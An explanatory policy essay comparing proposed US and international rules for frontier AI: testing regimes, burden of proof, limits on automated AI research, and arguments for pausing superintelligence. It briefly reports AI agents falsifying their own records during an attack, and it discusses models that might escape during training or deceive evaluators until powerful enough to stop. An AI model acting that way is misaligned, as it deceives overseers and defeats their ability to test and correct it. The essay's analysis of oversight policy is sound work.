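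A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit their plans before starting and get approval before any public release.

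The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. This list could cover models that people already use. For example, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face attack, in which agents falsified their own records. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the new department would have to decide how much deception to allow.

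| Proposal | Who tests? | Who can block, and on what grounds? | Internal use and automated research | Status and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry standards body with no law behind it | The body, or testers it approves | Nobody outside the developer | Only if members agree | Voluntary |
| Amodei's June proposal | A government agency or authorised private testers | The government, if the risk in any of four areas is unacceptable | Automated research is one of the four areas; the power to block concerns deployment | A proposal to legislators |
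| Anthropic's October draft | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | The government, if it can show a court a foreseeable and imminent risk of large-scale harm | Officials could block "use" as well as release; automated research is not a ground for blocking | Circulated privately; Anthropic says it will rewrite part of it |
| FRONTIER | Licensed private organisations | The Commerce Department, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | The November version adds self-improving AI as a catastrophic risk | In a House committee since July; the July version gives officials 180 days for each of three sets of rules |
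| MONITOR | Private verification organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval | The approval is for release | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |
| SAFE | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Tests before internal use; officials could limit automated research | Discussion draft of December 2; emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
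| Sanders and Casar | A new federal department would set the rules | The department, by refusing approval; a complete ban on superintelligence | Covers development itself | Unveiled on September 23; development pauses until the rules exist |

### Who has to prove what?

Suppose a careful evaluator thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a new model will help someone kill a million people. The expected loss is 20,000 deaths, 400 times the 50 casualties in Anthropic's draft. But the developer could argue that a harm with a 2 percent chance of happening is not imminent, and a judge might well agree. Under MONITOR, the developer would need approval, so the same evidence could keep the model off the market.

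If officials have to prove that a model is dangerous, they will sometimes fail to stop one that is, and if developers have to prove that it is safe, the public will sometimes lose a useful one. For most of today's models, it is reasonable to put the burden on officials, because people can correct many of the errors after release. But if a system surpassed every expert in virology, officials might not be able to prove that it was dangerous even if it was.

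A law could move the burden of proof to the developer once a model crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. Aircraft manufacturers already bear that burden, because they must show that a new design meets the standards before airlines can fly passengers in it. Amodei's comparison therefore supports a stricter rule than the one in his company's draft.

It also matters who chooses the tester. Anthropic's draft lets a developer pay its evaluator as long as the fee does not depend on the result, but an evaluator who fails a model may still lose next year's contract to a more lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims still rest on companies' own evaluations or on outside testers they select. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Under SAFE, the evaluators would be government staff,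 so developers would not choose them, but they would work beside the people they were judging and might hope for jobs with them later.

Government testing also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, would have to evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Low funding from Congress would therefore weaken the requirement. The institute suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since they would have only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

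Even under a stricter law, a shortage of testers could leave some tests unfinished. If an unfinished test counts as a pass, a system that takes a long time to understand is more likely to pass. If it counts as a fail, a small agency can unintentionally delay a whole industry. The delay is easier to correct, because Congress can fund more testers but nobody can recall a model that has been stolen or published.

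### Rules for AI that builds AI

A beyond-human system may affect its successor long before either is released. Several proposals address this, each stricter than the last. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop later models on their own. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's November revision of FRONTIER adds self-improvement as a kind of catastrophic risk.

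SAFE would let CAISI act on what it learned. CAISI could require a company to limit "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs to development, which might mean computing power, and to maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read the oversight requirement as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

Slower growth would make the tests more useful, since overseers have a better chance of evaluating a system that is only slightly more capable than they are. Smaller steps also keep old evidence relevant, because the new system differs less from the one people have already studied.

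But CAISI would have to measure growth in capability, and AI abilities are uneven. A model could gain little on average and still become far better at designing viruses. A limit on computing power is easier to check but misses improvements from better methods, which automated research would produce. "Meaningful" oversight is the least certain, because a company could pay people to approve experiments they don't understand. SAFE is right to regulate automated research, but these powers will achieve little until CAISI can measure what it is limiting.

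### Would the rules arrive in time?

None of these bills is law. Any that have not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the July version of FRONTIER as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, although she says they are still talking.

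The next Congress may be more willing to act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But President Trump has so far preferred voluntary agreements, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Democrats would therefore need the votes of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

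Some Republicans do want stronger powers. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the committee considering FRONTIER, supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Senate negotiators have considered combining a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill but still seemed a long way from a deal.

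A weak federal law could leave the public less protected than no federal law if it overrode state measures like those California proposed in November, which call for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories. SAFE's sponsors call it "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

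Even if SAFE became law as early as March 1, 2027, most of its measures would not start until September 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI able to replace the best human researchers in 2027. That forecast may well be wrong, but AI can change a lot in 18 months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview only eight months before SAFE's draft appeared.

SAFE's emergency powers would start almost immediately, which is its best feature for the near future. But officials can use these powers only if they know there is an emergency, and the evaluators who might tell them would not be in place until the later measures took effect. The sponsors could shorten this gap by starting incident reports and access for government testers at the same time as the emergency powers. Detailed standards could follow once officials had learned what the standards should require.

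### The case that no release test can be enough

A release test takes place after a system is built. It would come too late if the system could escape during training, and its results would be uninformative if the system could behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. People who find this argument convincing want the decision to come before development.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both a broad scientific consensus that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A developer could not meet the first condition with a test result alone, because people who disagree with the developer would also have to examine the evidence and accept it. The second condition matters because even a sound safety argument does not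 give a company the right to take a risk on everyone's behalf.

The best objection to the first condition is that it may be impossible to meet. Scientists can't study a superintelligence that doesn't exist, and some may keep doubting its safety no matter what evidence weaker systems provide. A ban presented as temporary could then become permanent, and every life a safe superintelligence would have saved would be lost.

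However, before a bridge is built, engineers often agree that it will stand, because they understand its materials and the forces on it. A consensus about superintelligence would need a comparable theory of how AI systems acquire their goals. Nobody has one, so the condition is hard to meet, but it is not absurd. The *Statement* would be stronger if it named who would judge whether a consensus existed.

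The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reaches a similar conclusion but is more pessimistic. It expects a superintelligence built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, so it considers the tests irrelevant. In 2025 its governance researchers proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and stop research leading towards superintelligence. Inspectors would verify the limits by tracking AI chips. MIRI has also welcomed smaller steps. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, which it published, praises that bill for requiring officials to study whether AI could reach superintelligence and to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, which could even include nationalisation.

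Enforcement is the hardest problem for MIRI's plan. Large training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, so inspectors could count them. But chips can be diverted. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of the company's chips to China through a firm called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had been unaware of it.

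Better training methods would also let developers do more with fewer chips, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit. Stopping research on these methods as well would mean policing what scientists study and share. This is conceivable, since governments already restrict some nuclear research, but it would give the enforcers a great deal of power that they could misuse. MIRI can reply that these drawbacks are small compared with extinction. That is true if extinction is the likely outcome, but MIRI's critics doubt that it is.

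Geoffrey Irving makes an argument that requires less confidence. He helped invent the debate method, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and was until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. He doesn't claim this figure is precise. It reflects several basic disputes about AI that he doesn't expect researchers to settle until it is too late to change course, so he wants to pause development now.

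This is the most persuasive of the three positions because readers can reject Irving's number and still accept his reasoning. Someone who put the risk at 5 percent would also have reason to want the disputes settled first. But if the disputes won't be settled in time, it is unclear what would end the pause. If only building a superintelligence can settle them, Irving's pause would in practice be permanent. To answer this, he would need to show that work on weaker systems, or better theory, could settle some of the disputes during the pause.

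A second objection is that a pause in the United States alone could let China catch up. Under Bostrom's model, someone who accepts Irving's 50 percent should wait roughly four to nine years, depending on how fast safety research reduces the risk, but the American lead is probably a matter of months. Once that lead was gone, a Chinese company might build the same system without knowing any more about how to make it safe.

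So a long pause needs an agreement with China, and Sanders and Casar's bill would direct the new department to seek one. Roll Call reports that Casar has faced objections, including from the technology industry, to requiring a pause in the United States without an international agreement. Representative Ro Khanna called in September for a deal with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", the same week that China's president, Xi Jinping, was in Washington on a state visit. But Trump had just told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". As long as leaders believe that, each has a reason to break an agreement that the other can't verify.

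In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools would be useful even to people who oppose a pause today, because without them governments could not choose to pause later. By asking for them, the signatories also acknowledge that the means of enforcing a long pause don't yet exist.

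### Who has the right to decide?

A developer doesn't gain the right to put other people at risk by knowing the most about its system. If a company believes its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, it may be the best judge of that number, but the eight billion people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it. Independent evaluators could correct the company's estimate, but they weren't elected either and would have no better claim to decide that the risk was acceptable.

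Elected governments have a better claim to decide, but they can abuse that power. An official who can block a model can also delay a political opponent's product or clear a friend's, which is why Amodei asks for safeguards against favouritism. A legislature is slower and less expert, but it debates in public and voters can remove its members. The most defensible arrangement would have the legislature set the limit on risk, evaluators estimate whether a system meets it, and officials decide whether to allow its release, publishing their reasons and allowing appeals.

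Even this arrangement gives most of the people affected no say. People in Kenya or Brazil can't vote in American elections, but they would also suffer if an American company caused a catastrophe. This is the strongest moral argument for an international role in oversight, although no international body now has both the expertise and the authority to take it on.

Polls give a general picture of what the American public wants. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent of US adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, and 72 percent wanted independent experts to run safety tests. Later that year, a Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 US adults found that 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

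The poll's wording matters more than its margin of error from sampling, which is only about two percentage points with 2,000 respondents. "Proven safe" sounds attractive and doesn't mention what people might lose by waiting, and the institute campaigns for a ban. Gallup's question is better because it includes a downside. Support might fall further if the question mentioned China or a delayed cancer treatment.

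Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November, more than half of voters said AI and data centres mattered a lot to them. That result doesn't separate fears about superintelligence from complaints about electricity bills. In December, Transformer, the publication Hashim and colleagues write for, reported its own poll, in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. Together, the polls suggest public support for binding rules and outside tests. They don't show that the public prefers MONITOR to SAFE, or that it would support a ban after hearing the best arguments on both sides.

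### Agreements between countries

International agreements are far weaker than the bills in Congress. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

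The alerts could still be valuable, since victims may not notice a break-in themselves and the next one may be in another country. But a developer can decide for itself that outside testing is not appropriate. The United States and China did not sign the Call, and neither did Google or Meta, whose models also entered other companies' systems in 2026.

Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN can give a voice to countries that have no frontier developers, which neither Congress nor the Paris Call does. But it can't compel the United States or China, the two countries that matter most, because each holds a veto in the Security Council. In September,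 Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Guterres's term ends on December 31, so his successor will have to pursue the request. If countries meet the deadline, they will have a framework in November 2027. Each government will then have to decide whether to turn it into law.
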